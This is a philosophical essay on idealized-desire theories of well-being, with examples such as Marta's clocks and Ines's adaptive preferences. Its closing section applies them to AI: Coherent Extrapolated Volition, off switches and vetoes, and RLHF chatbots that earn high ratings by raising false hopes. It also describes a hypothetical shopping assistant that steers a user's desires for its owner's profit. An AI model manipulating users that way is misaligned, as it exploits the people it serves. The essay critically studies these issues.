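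Ahlin (2018), in *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?*, tries to say when an outsider may judge someone else's desire inauthentic. He is concerned with patients whose wishes seem to come from an illness, such as people with anorexia who report that they would rather die than gain weight. He argues that to make this judgment, we need sufficient reason to believe that the person would disapprove of the desire if she reflected on it critically and with full information. He looks for two signs of this: the desire has causes alien to her, and it departs from her "practical identity", the settled pattern of thinking and reacting that marks her character. Without such evidence, we should presume that the desire is her own. Ahlin adds that even an inauthentic desire doesn't by itself justify overriding what a patient wants.

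The smoker meets this standard because she already disapproves of her craving. Noggle can agree that the craving should be removed, since her wish to be healthy matters more to her. Marta doesn't meet the standard, because she knows how her love of clocks began and approves of it, and it fits the rest of her character. Both views therefore allow us to remove some learned desires without a general rule against learned desires.

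Anorexia is a harder case for Noggle. A woman who has had the illness since she was twelve may have arranged her days, her friendships and her idea of self-control around not eating. Her desire to be thin then looks central, and his limit would protect it. He could treat her case like Randy's by pointing to other central desires, such as wanting to live or to have children, and she will often have some. But if she sincerely puts thinness above all of them, her integrity seems to count against the treatment that would save her. Ahlin's test gives a more welcome answer, but that answer depends on what she would think after informed reflection, and someone must first decide how much of the illness to remove.

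## Which accounts avoid the objections, and at what cost?

If a person's good depended on her actual desires, nobody would have to decide how much of an illness to remove before asking what she wants, and Marta's good wouldn't depend on an adviser who doesn't care about clocks. Some philosophers defend theories of this kind. Others keep a little idealization or replace desire with a different attitude.

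### Counting desires as they are

The simplest alternative to an idealized-desire account is an actual-desire theory:

*Something is good in itself for a person if and only if, and because, she actually wants it for its own sake.*

Mark Murphy defended a theory of this sort in the 1990s. Lin (2021), who doesn't accept subjectivism himself, summarizes in *Philosopher Spotlight* his own argument that subjectivists don't need to appeal to the attitudes people would have if they were fully informed or fully rational.

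The theory treats the woman's mistake about the glass of bleach as one about means, since her desire for water needs no correction. Carlsmith's Alfred made the same kind of mistake about his robot puppy. In both cases we only have to ask whether the actual person got what they wanted, without imagining what a better-informed person would want.

Marta's clocks count as part of her good because she wants to repair them for their own sake. She has no adviser, so she can't be alienated from one, and there are no imagined conditions to distort the result.

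Actual-desire theories have difficulty when someone has no desire for a thing that would plainly do them good, such as Sobel's pineapple or a cat for lonely Dave. Noggle thinks that if an actual-desire theorist counts the cat as good for Dave because he wants company, the theory relies on hypothetical desires again.

### What satisfies a desire?

In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle compares two formulas, which come to roughly this:

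- **Hypothetical version (H):** I am better off if I want X and get either X or anything I would want if I knew everything that amounts to getting X.
- **Actual version (A):** I am better off if I want X and get either X or anything that amounts to getting X.

Formula A doesn't mention information or hypothetical desires, but wanting something isn't the same as wanting whatever amounts to it. Someone who asks to see Venus may be annoyed to be shown the morning star, although they are the same planet. Noggle concludes that formula A relies on a hypothetical kind of satisfaction, in which the cat *would* satisfy Dave's desire if he knew what good company cats are.

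If so, modest corrections to a person's desires again lead toward an ideal observer, and Noggle sees no obvious place to stop. Jane has no desire to go skiing, but she would love it if she tried it, and a ski trip would make her an excellent present. If skiing counts as good for her because she wants to have fun, then opera should count as good for someone who wants to hear good music, even if they would need an education to appreciate it.

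The objection seems only partly right. Water quenches your thirst even if you think it is gin, and a cat on Dave's lap is company whether or not he knew beforehand that it would be. An actual-desire theorist can say that the company is good in itself for Dave and the cat is a means to it. Likewise, once Jane is enjoying herself on the slopes, she has the fun she wanted all along.

Opera is a harder case. If the woman who wants good music has in mind music she can enjoy as she is, opera doesn't give her what she wants. If she means music she could learn to enjoy, it might, but then the hypothetical is part of her own desire rather than something the theorist added. Often she won't have anything so definite in mind, and the theorist will have to decide how generously to interpret her desire. So an actual-desire theory still faces some hard questions about changed circumstances, though fewer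 than a theory based on what an ideal observer would want.

### Being drawn to something

Actual-desire theories also face the problem that people can want things for their own sake without finding them at all appealing. Quinn's man who turns on radios is the usual example, and the woman who wants to turn on taps may be like him. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, argues that "want" must have two senses, because one friend could say to another, without contradiction, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do." He borrows the remark from Derek Parfit.

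In the behavioural sense, wanting something means being disposed to try to get it, so we want to do whatever we do voluntarily. In the other sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, we want only what appeals to us. He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who longs for a walk in the country but goes with a sinking heart to comfort a depressed acquaintance. Gosling wanted, in the behavioural sense, to make the visit, since he chose it, but he wasn't attracted to it at all.

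Heathwood's theory counts only attraction:

*Something is good for a person if and only if, and because, she is genuinely attracted to it. The more strongly it attracts her, the better it is for her.*

Parfit also imagined making someone an addict. She wakes every morning with an overwhelming desire for an injection, and there is always plenty of the drug. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If every satisfied desire is a benefit, Parfit would benefit her by giving her a desire she can satisfy every day. On Heathwood's theory, he wouldn't benefit her if she were merely moved to inject the drug and didn't find it appealing.

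Measuring the strength of desires by choices also causes trouble. In an example of Fred Feldman's, Lois overhears someone at a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, without emotion, and so forms a desire not to be eaten by one. She would pay more to satisfy this desire than to satisfy any other she has that day. If we measure desires by choices, the overheard remark has given her a tremendous benefit. Heathwood's measure avoids this result because Lois feels no enthusiasm about the matter.

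The theory also implies that turning on taps does the woman good if she loves the squeak of the handle, but not if her desire is only a leftover from conditioning and taps hold no appeal for her. Brandt hoped to draw a similar line by having people dwell on the facts until their empty desires faded. Heathwood can draw it by asking how taps strike the woman now, without therapy or questions about how her desire began. Much of the appeal of stripping away acquired desires comes from cases like the joyless tap-turner, and a theory based on attraction can handle them without removing Marta's interest in clocks.

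Heathwood's account handles the bleach case less neatly. He doubts that only intrinsic desires matter, citing the father who wants to see A's on his son's report card. But the thirsty woman may be strongly attracted to drinking what is in the glass. Heathwood could say, as he does of the cherry pie, that drinking it is a small good outweighed by its consequences. That answer is tolerable, though it is odd to find any good in drinking bleach.

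The theory also gives no grounds for objecting to an implanted desire that its owner finds appealing. The woman who was hypnotized to love counting bathroom tiles is as strongly drawn to tiles as Marta is to clocks.

### Valuing, and a different use for idealization

Dale Dorsey links a person's good to what she values instead of what attracts her. A recovering addict may crave a drug that she doesn't value at all, and Dorsey thinks it would be alienating to tell her that taking it is good for her. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, states the view this way:

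*Something is good for a person if and only if she would believe it to be good for her if her beliefs about her own good were coherent and she had fully considered the relevant ways that the thing might be.*

Kelley explains why Dorsey thinks this differs from an ordinary idealized-desire account, although it looks like one with "believe" in place of "want". Dorsey says that a person's good depends on the values she *actually has*, and uses idealization to explain what it is to value something. A subjectivist could instead say that her good depends on the values she *would have* if she were informed and rational. Dorsey holds that the central idea of subjectivism requires some idealization of people's attitudes, but not the kind most subjectivists have in mind.

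Suppose someone thinks being a philosopher would be good for her because she expects it to bring fame and fortune. If she would no longer think it good for her once she learned what philosophers earn, then on Dorsey's view she doesn't value being a philosopher even now. An ideal adviser would tell her that her values should be different, whereas Dorsey would say that she has misidentified them.

Marta does well under the full-consideration requirement because she has to consider what repairing clocks might be like, which she already knows, and not how she came to like it. The coherence requirement has less predictable results. If Marta believes that repairing clocks is good for her but also that nothing people first do for money is good for them, she could make her beliefs coherent by giving up either one, and the formula doesn't determine which.

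Kelley's own objection concerns people who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. Felicity comes to believe this in a graduate seminar and never changes her mind. She has a loving family, a successful career, many friends and great skill at the piano, and dies peacefully at eighty-five. Mallory reaches the same conclusion, then spends the rest of her life in a secret prison, where her captors torture her every day. Both women's beliefs are coherent, and we can suppose that both have considered everything fully. Dorsey's formula then implies that nothing benefits Felicity after the seminar. If we extend the formula to what is bad for a person, it also implies that nothing harms Mallory, so Felicity's later life is no better for her than Mallory's is for Mallory.

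Kelley thinks everyone should reject this, whatever theory of well-being they prefer. It would also imply, strangely, that if Marta took the seminar and found the arguments convincing, repairing clocks would stop being good for her that afternoon, even if she went home and enjoyed it as much as ever.

### Settling for ordinary good conditions

A theorist who still wants to correct desires can correct them less:

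*Something is good for a person if and only if she would want it for herself in ordinary good conditions, with the relevant information available to her and without delusion, depression or overwhelming emotion.*

This draws on Rosati's description of ordinary optimal conditions and on Norlin's suggestion that an adviser should know only what the person could know. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* makes a related distinction between theories based on actual, informed and ideal preferences, and argues that informed-preference theories are more plausible than their critics in economics and philosophy think.

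Marta is already more or less in ordinary good conditions, so her interest in clocks still counts toward her good. The adviser is not alien to her, and the account does not require anyone to experience a vast number of different lives.

But considering only available information gives the wrong result in the bleach case. Even if nobody could find out that the glass contains bleach, drinking it would still be bad for the woman. The theorist could instead require her relevant beliefs to be true, whether or not anyone could discover the truth, and leave her character and tastes as they are. This change seems sensible. It requires more knowledge than anyone ordinarily has, but only about a few things, and it gives no reason to remove an acquired desire.

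The account still does not exclude the joyless tap-turner, because she knows all about taps and is perfectly calm. To exclude her, a theorist would have to borrow Heathwood's restriction.

### Taking pleasure in things

Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, proposes that pleasure is what makes the right attitudes the right ones:

*Something is good for a person, because of her attitude towards it, if and only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it.*

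A matching formula links what is bad for a person to displeasure. Pallies treats good and bad separately because of cases like this. Three violinists play at a party. Newbie expects nobody to listen and would be thrilled if they did. Diva assumes that everyone will listen and would be furious if they didn't. Paycheck doesn't care. An attentive audience would be very good for Newbie and do little for Diva, while an inattentive one would be very bad for Diva and do Newbie little harm. A single scale of preference can't easily capture this difference, since Newbie and Diva both prefer an attentive audience.

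Unlike hedonism, the theory counts some things as good for a person apart from the pleasure they bring. The violinists are so absorbed in playing that they never find out whether anyone listened. If people did listen, Newbie's life contains an extra good but no extra pleasure. Similarly, both the repaired clock and the satisfaction of having repaired it are good for Marta.

Pallies argues against theories based on valuing with the case of Eva, whose parents always told her that it is better to walk to work through the park than through the city. She believed them as a child and still does. She values her walks in the park and thinks they are good for her, but she takes no pleasure in them. If this attitude gradually disappeared, she wouldn't seem to lose anything, whereas a painter who stopped caring about painting would lose a great deal.

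Eva, like Marta, learned her attitude. Many people who are suspicious of acquired desires probably have someone like Eva in mind, who has adopted a view from other people and never made it her own. On Pallies's theory, her walks do her no good (unless they are good for some other reason) because she takes no pleasure in them. Her parents' influence is irrelevant, since her walks would count as good for her if they had taught her to love the park.

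Pallies appeals to what a person is *disposed* to enjoy, so his theory can also cover the pineapple, which Sobel is presumably already disposed to enjoy. But the difficulty Noggle raised about satisfaction also arises for dispositions. If someone who would enjoy opera only after four years of lessons counts as disposed to enjoy it, then nearly everyone is disposed to enjoy nearly everything. If she doesn't count, the theorist needs to say how much a person may change before a disposition stops being hers. One possible answer is Noggle's limit, which allows only changes that leave her central concerns in place.

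Pallies doesn't offer a complete theory of well-being, and he leaves open whether knowledge or achievement might be good for people regardless of their attitudes. He also sets aside the cases of the man who counts blades of grass and the man who mistakes petrol for gin, since every subjectivist has to deal with them. He would rather explain away our intuitions about such cases than change the theory to exclude them.

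### Learning to want very little

Suppose Ines left school at eight to look after her brothers. She has never had money of her own, and she eats whatever the others leave. She is content, and when an evening class opens on her street, she says she doesn't want to go and means it.

In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Jon Elster calls preferences like hers adaptive. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster argues that the fox's preference can't justify leaving him without grapes, since he has it only because he is convinced he won't get any. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the same concern to poverty and to the position of women. People who have had to make do with very little may learn to be satisfied with it, and a theory that judges their well-being by their satisfaction or desires will imply that they are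 doing well. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, this is a widely voiced reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of well-being.

Ines's case is the strongest argument for stripping away acquired desires. Like a fondness for clocks, her contentment may survive any amount of information, but it is much harder to accept that it settles what is good for her. If we could remove the desires she acquired through deprivation, perhaps we would find out what she really wants.

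Yet stripping works less well here than it seems to. Removing Ines's resignation doesn't give her a wish to learn, because she never formed one. It might reveal that she wants more to eat, since hunger isn't acquired, but the stripped Ines may have no opinion about the evening class. And if the theorist removes everything Ines learned in those years, she will lose her devotion to her brothers as well as her resignation. To remove only the resignation, the theorist must already have some idea of which lessons were bad for her.

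Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences are a reason against idealizing. He thinks it is a mistake to use ideal conditions, including conditions of autonomy, to erase or replace people's adapted attitudes. He also thinks subjectivists can explain, without idealizing, why these people's well-being shouldn't be limited to getting the little they want.

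Ines may already have desires the class would serve, such as wanting to read her brothers' letters without help. If she would come to love learning, the class would also satisfy desires she doesn't have yet.

If we appeal to future desires, we may have to conclude that a person is better off uneducated. Suppose that if Ines stays at home, her few desires will give her satisfaction worth 5 a week and no frustration. If she attends the class, she will want more, and her satisfaction will rise to 9. If she then finds work that uses what she has learned, her frustration might be only 2, leaving her with 7, so the class is better for her. But if nobody will employ her, her frustration might be 6, leaving her with 3. Counting her desires then favours keeping her uneducated, which is very close to what Sen and Nussbaum objected to. Lin raises a related problem for theories that base a person's reasons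 on her future desires. Those desires can depend on what she does now, so such theories need a way to determine which of her possible future desires count.

A subjectivist can accept the arithmetic but deny that it justifies anything. Elster's point was that the fox's preference doesn't justify the *distribution* of grapes. Similarly, Ines may be entitled to an education even if a class she doesn't want wouldn't benefit her. If her lack of interest results from the way others have treated her, they can hardly use it as an excuse. But this reply doesn't remove the impression that Ines is badly off as well as unfairly treated.

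Serene Khader addresses that impression by relying on a conception of human flourishing. According to a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she argues that public institutions should intervene in the lives of women with what she calls inappropriately adaptive preferences. Her approach is perfectionist, since it starts from an idea of a good human life, but it is also deliberative. It is meant to be sensitive to culture, respect the women's agency and autonomy, and help them achieve deeply held desires for flourishing they already have.

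In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader quotes researchers who say that girls in sub-Saharan Africa struggle to finish school because they can't make decisions about their own lives, and that girls in Vietnam can't imagine expressing their own opinions. She observes that such claims have become a staple of stories about women in the global South. Ines may have turned down the class because nobody else would feed her brothers that evening, or because her family would punish her for going. Her refusal would then be a sensible choice among bad options, though it is easy to assume that she, too, can't decide for herself. A theorist who deleted her refusal as a product of deprivation would be discarding her judgment, and would do better to ask her why she refused.

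### The accounts side by side

The tap-turner in the table is the version who gets no enjoyment from turning taps. "Good" means good in itself for the person, unless otherwise noted in the entry.

| Account | Drinking the bleach | Marta's clocks | Turning on taps | The class for Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Not good | Good, if her love of clocks survives the information | Good, if the desire survives it | Good, if she would want it once she knew what it was like |
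| Brandt's test | Not good | Good, unless dwelling on the facts ends the desire | Not good, if imagining dry taps ends the desire | Good, if the test would make her want it |
| Actual desires | Not good | Good | Good | Good only as a means, unless she comes to want it |
| Genuine attraction | Good in one small respect, terrible overall | Good | Not good | Not good until it attracts her |
| Dorsey | Not good | Good, if she would still believe so after full consideration | Not good, unless she would believe otherwise | Good, if she would believe so after full consideration |
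| Ordinary good conditions | Not good, if the theorist requires true beliefs | Good | Good | Unclear, since deprivation is her ordinary condition |
| Disposition to take pleasure | Good in one small respect, terrible overall | Good | Not good | Good, if she is already disposed to enjoy it |

Only the first two accounts put Marta's clocks at much risk. Under full information the risk is small unless the theorist also removes acquired desires, while under Brandt's test it depends on how her desire responds to repetition. The accounts that best protect the clocks have the drawbacks shown in the last column because they take people largely as they are. In *Alienation, Deprivation, and the Well-being of Persons*, Yelle (2014) thinks this trade-off is typical, since theories that avoid alienation usually explain deprivation less well. He looks for a balance by tying well-being partly to the capacities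 that make someone a person, including the capacity for autonomy.

### Which verdicts count against any theory?

Almost everyone agrees that the bleach is bad for the woman, that Felicity has a better life than Mallory, and that an activity Marta loves and enjoys does her some good. A hedonist will count her enjoyment as good for her, and someone who believes in objective goods may count her skill as well. So leaving Marta's repairs out altogether counts against an account, whatever theory one prefers. Counting joyless tap-turning as a benefit is nearly as hard to defend, since the only reason to do so is a prior commitment to counting every intrinsic desire.

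Newborns are a problem for subjectivism in general. Lin rejects nearly all existing subjectivist theories because of what they imply about newborns' well-being. Dorsey's theory looks especially vulnerable, because a newborn has no beliefs about its own good, while Pallies's may do better, because a baby can take pleasure in milk and warmth. Removing acquired desires doesn't help, since a newborn has hardly any.

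The verdict on Ines depends far more on whether one accepts subjectivism. Suppose she goes to the class for a year and understands all of it, but never cares about it or finds a use for it. Someone who thinks knowledge is good for everyone will say that the year benefited her and that any theory denying this is mistaken. A subjectivist will say that it didn't, and will see the other verdict as an example of the alienation that made objective theories unattractive. But if she comes to love the class, it can by then be good for her under every account in the table, as long as her enthusiasm would survive that account's test.

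## Do the objections hold when idealized desires are a target for an AI?

Ines can ignore a philosopher's theory of well-being that is wrong about her, but she couldn't ignore a powerful AI that acted on it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should be guided by what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and its first task would be to find out what people would want to replace it with. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean roughly what a person wants once we allow for her mistakes. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B.

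### Estimating what is good for someone

crazy88 and co-author Luke Muehlhauser argue that some objections to ideal-adviser theories have less force against this proposal. An ideal-adviser theory *defines* what is good for a person, so it has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. An AI that extrapolates her volition only has to *estimate* what is good for her, accurately enough to bring about what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". An estimate can be useful even if it can't separate two very similar lives.

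The argument is weaker when the errors are all in the same direction. If some of a hundred extrapolated versions of Marta overestimate how much clocks matter to her and others underestimate it, averaging their estimates will partly cancel the errors. But if the extrapolation has removed the love of clocks from all of them, every estimate will be zero, and averaging won't correct it.

What the AI is estimating also matters. If Marta's good simply is what her idealized self would want, the AI is approximating a standard that she may have good reason to reject. If her good is something else, such as getting what attracts her, the desires of an idealized self with no interest in clocks are poor evidence of it, and the AI would learn more by watching her at the workbench.

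Yudkowsky himself uses extrapolation as a definition as well as a way of estimating, though he defines rightness rather than well-being. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a website where he set out his views, extrapolating a person's present way of making decisions fixes what "right" means for her. Taking a pill that makes you want to kill people doesn't make killing right, because the extrapolation starts from the mind you have now. This favours Marta. The theory also distinguishes valid arguments from influences that merely change someone's mind, and it draws the line where the person herself would. Marta could reasonably count a hundred rehearsals of her old wages, like the pill, as a mere influence.

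### A parliament of Martas

To show that extrapolation can avoid most of Sobel's objections, crazy88 and Muehlhauser describe a model based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on what should happen and trade votes.

Suppose Marta's parliament has ten members. Three love clocks and badly want her to keep her workshop, while the other seven slightly prefer a piano in that room. On a simple vote, the piano wins by seven to three. But the seven care more about where she goes on holiday, and four of them prefer the sea while three prefer the mountains. The clock lovers, who only slightly prefer the sea, offer to vote for the mountains if the three mountain lovers will vote for the workshop. The workshop and the mountains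 then each win by six to four.

| Sobel's objection | Does the parliament meet it? |
|---|---|
| A person's informed selves at different ages disagree | Yes, since they can vote and trade |
| Suddenly remembering a life is unlike living it | Yes, since no member has to live many lives and then recover the memories |
| That process might drive the adviser insane | Yes, though some members may have gone mad along their own paths |
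| The adviser might think an ordinary life worse than death | No |

The essay acknowledges other problems. No member has lived every life, so some may misjudge what they haven't experienced. Choosing members at random could fill the parliament with mad people. And if the simulations are detailed enough to be people, the AI may owe them something. A commenter on the essay asks why a parliament should settle how to weigh one person's conflicting selves when nobody thinks it settles how to weigh different people's interests.

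The result depends heavily on what happens when the members can't agree. In a 2023 note to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of Bostrom's original scheme, in which a randomly chosen member decides everything if talks fail. Suppose 99 of 100 members want a life that each values at +1, and the last wants one that the others value at −100. If talks fail, the 99 can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do slightly better by giving the last member everything in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky was discussing a parliament of different people, but one self-hating version of Marta could make the same threat. That version couldn't if Marta's present life continued whenever talks failed.

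Yudkowsky also replies to the objection the parliament leaves unanswered. In a comment on crazy88's essay, he suggests that the adviser's gloom comes from a known human bias: losses hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. An adviser who has known a splendid life therefore sees an ordinary one as a terrible loss. Because this bias makes people's choices inconsistent, the AI would have to correct for it anyway. The AI could also give the adviser an accurate model of how the actual person would feel.

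That seems a good answer for an adviser whose judgement suffers only from the contrast, but an adviser stripped of acquired desires could predict Marta's delight at a ticking clock perfectly and still give it little weight. The parliament can't help either if all ten members have lost their love of clocks, because none of them will offer a trade for the workshop.

### Correcting beliefs while keeping values

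Stripping needn't be part of the extrapolation at all. In a separate comment on the essay, Yudkowsky describes a more modest first step:

1. The AI builds a model that accurately predicts a person's decisions.
2. It separates the model's final values, or what she wants for its own sake, from its beliefs about the world.
3. It replaces her beliefs with its own, which are more accurate.
4. It runs the model again to see what she would choose.

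The original model predicts that the woman will drink the bleach. In the corrected model, she still values water but knows what is in the glass, so she chooses something else.

The effect on Marta depends on how the model records her desire to repair clocks. Correcting her belief that customers will pay removes her reason to repair them if the model records the desire only as a means to money, but leaves that reason in place if it records clock repair as a final value. It makes no difference that she once learned to want it.

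The AI could easily get this wrong. While customers were paying, Marta would have behaved much the same whether she loved clocks or needed the money, so an AI that modeled her from those years might treat her love of clocks as a means to earning money. Her unpaid repairs are better evidence, although they might be a habit like the joyless tap-turner's. Yudkowsky expects any accurate model of human decisions to be messy, and doesn't think working out a volition from it would be simple.

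His later steps put the clocks at more risk, because they would also let the model reflect for longer, learn more about itself and perhaps choose some changes to itself. In Yudkowsky's 2004 example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but the AI finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, this Fred is horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

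The change in Fred is justified because he already disapproves of acting on hatred and wants to be rid of it. The clock repairer who hated her old job may feel something similar about her hobby, but Marta doesn't. The fact that Fred would reject the plan once his hatred had faded isn't enough to justify the change, because Marta might also give up clocks once her love of them had faded.

Yudkowsky's proposal contains a rule that could protect Marta. Before working out a person's volition, the AI asks whether that person wants a given desire to count towards it. Marta would say yes about her interest in clocks. But the rule helps only if the AI asks her early enough. After a long series of small changes, each approved by the previous version of her, the Marta who answers may no longer care about clocks.

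An example in Yudkowsky's comment about losses and gains suggests asking people before their desires change. If someone gave him heroin, he would become an addict who thought it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want the addict's enthusiasm to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather have his possible futures judged by his current values, including how far to satisfy desires he doesn't have yet. By the same reasoning, we should use Marta's current values to judge a future in which she has stopped loving clocks.

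### Living in a world chosen by strangers

Marta can ignore an adviser in a thought experiment, but if an AI acts on the adviser's wishes, she has to live with the results whether or not she accepts the adviser's authority. Yudkowsky writes that the AI's conclusions would have no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match them. This answers a critic who thinks people would owe the AI their agreement, but it doesn't help someone who dislikes the world the AI makes.

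Yudkowsky does try to measure the danger by a volition's distance from the person. The distance is short if she would readily agree with the volition once someone explained it, and medium if she would need long education and argument first. At a long distance, she would find it "blankly incomprehensible", as Carlsmith found galaxy Joe's patterns of light. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world over to such a volition, but he would want a reason he could understand.

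He also wanted the AI to weigh our distant selves' warnings more heavily than their positive demands. If those selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. He soon came to treat this as a rule people might choose to add later. The rule would keep Marta out of the choir if only her distant self wanted her to sing. But it wouldn't protect her clocks, because a stripped self has no warning to give about them. If some large improvement left nobody making clock springs, none of the selves the AI consulted would object.

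Since the AI acts only on wishes that people share, it might leave hobbies alone. Arbital contrasts being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose, with pizza toppings, about which people would still disagree. The AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. Marta's clocks seem to belong with the pizza toppings. However, stripping away acquired desires would weaken this protection by making the extrapolated selves much more alike, and the AI would then mistake agreement produced by its own method for a wish that humanity shares.

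### Who could say no?

One safeguard is to let actual people reject the result. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He thinks the programmers may keep an off switch but should not be able to steer the outcome, because that would let them impose their own wishes on everyone.

He also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but recoil from interracial marriage. A veto would give power to people's prejudices as well as their good sense. A judge would probably notice a catastrophe, but would find it much harder to notice that millions of people had each lost something they loved.

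Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes and then extrapolated versions of the project's contributors approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of anyone's extrapolated will that would disregard other people if they had unchecked power. After a second rejection, it shuts down. This might stop a selfish majority, but it does little about alienation, because the voters are extrapolated too and won't miss any learned desires the process has removed from them.

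Requiring the actual person's consent protects Marta better. Yudkowsky recommends something similar between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should go no further. An AI could follow the same rule in matters that mainly concern one person. It couldn't give everyone a veto over shared decisions, because one person could then block any change. Yudkowsky also argues against *starting* from separate individual volitions, because any mistake in the rules for how people affect one another would then be permanent.

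Requiring consent has a disadvantage for people like Ines, who may turn down the evening class because she has learned to expect so little. The AI could still make sure that the class exists, that someone else feeds her brothers, and that she can change her mind. It would also have to avoid pressing her, since a sufficiently persuasive AI could get almost anyone to agree.

### Informed preferences in current AI systems

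Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually give these ratings before anyone knows how the advice turned out, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy that resembles an informed-desire account. They simulated the consequences of following the advice and showed them to the evaluator before asking for a rating. During training, another language model took the place of human evaluators.

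Two hundred people then shopped with a chatbot trained in one way or the other. Right after the conversation, people rated the two about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the ordinary chatbot and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the ordinary chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64 per cent with the ordinary chatbot and 23 per cent with the other.

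These are large differences, and the method doesn't remove anyone's desires. In the mathematics, the user's preferences stay fixed while the evaluator's information improves. In the study, the researchers even told participants what to want, such as a television with 8K resolution. The results therefore support correcting beliefs, as when doing so saves the woman from the bleach, but they don't show what happens when information changes someone's aims.

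*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, goes further. It accepts that asking people what they would prefer if a belief turned out to be false improves on ordinary feedback. But it objects that people may answer in line with what they already believe, and that the method still makes accuracy depend on preference instead of on the facts. This objection is fair when the aim is to train an AI to be truthful, but it has less force for Marta's Saturday, because much of what the AI needs to know there is what she prefers.

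An AI can help the actual user think instead of simulating a wiser one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a language model that leads users through a dialogue about their values and then uses what they say to guide an AI system. Alienation is much less of a worry here, since the person who reflects is also the one who lives with the result. However, her reflection can go only as far as her own thinking takes her in the time she has.

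*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its chatbot, Claude, already includes an idealized standard: the acceptable kinds of reliance on Claude are those a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. The document, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, pairs this standard with respect for users' right to make decisions about their own lives and a warning against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. On Yudkowsky's scale, the standard extrapolates only a very short distance from a user's actual desires.

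Other recent writers doubt that there is a single idealized answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner but doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects that the proposal gives precedence to a volition that nobody can know in practice. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that people actually have the "thick and particularistic morality" of their own culture. If so, people's morals are learned, just as Marta's love of clocks was, and an AI that set aside everything learned would have very little left to extrapolate.

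AI also gives people a new reason to care where their desires come from. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form some of their preferences while using an AI, so the system helps create the preferences it then tries to satisfy. If success means only satisfying expressed preferences, that measure can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has taught them to want what it offers.

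Suppose a shopping assistant gradually leads Marta to buy new clocks instead of mending old ones. She knows what the new clocks are like, and she enjoys them. She acquired this desire, as she did her love of repairing, but its origin is more worrying because the assistant's owner chose to influence her for profit. Even so, an AI that aims to satisfy her idealized desires needn't exclude this one. It could tell her how she came to want the clocks and see whether she still does, while someone stops the assistant from steering her.
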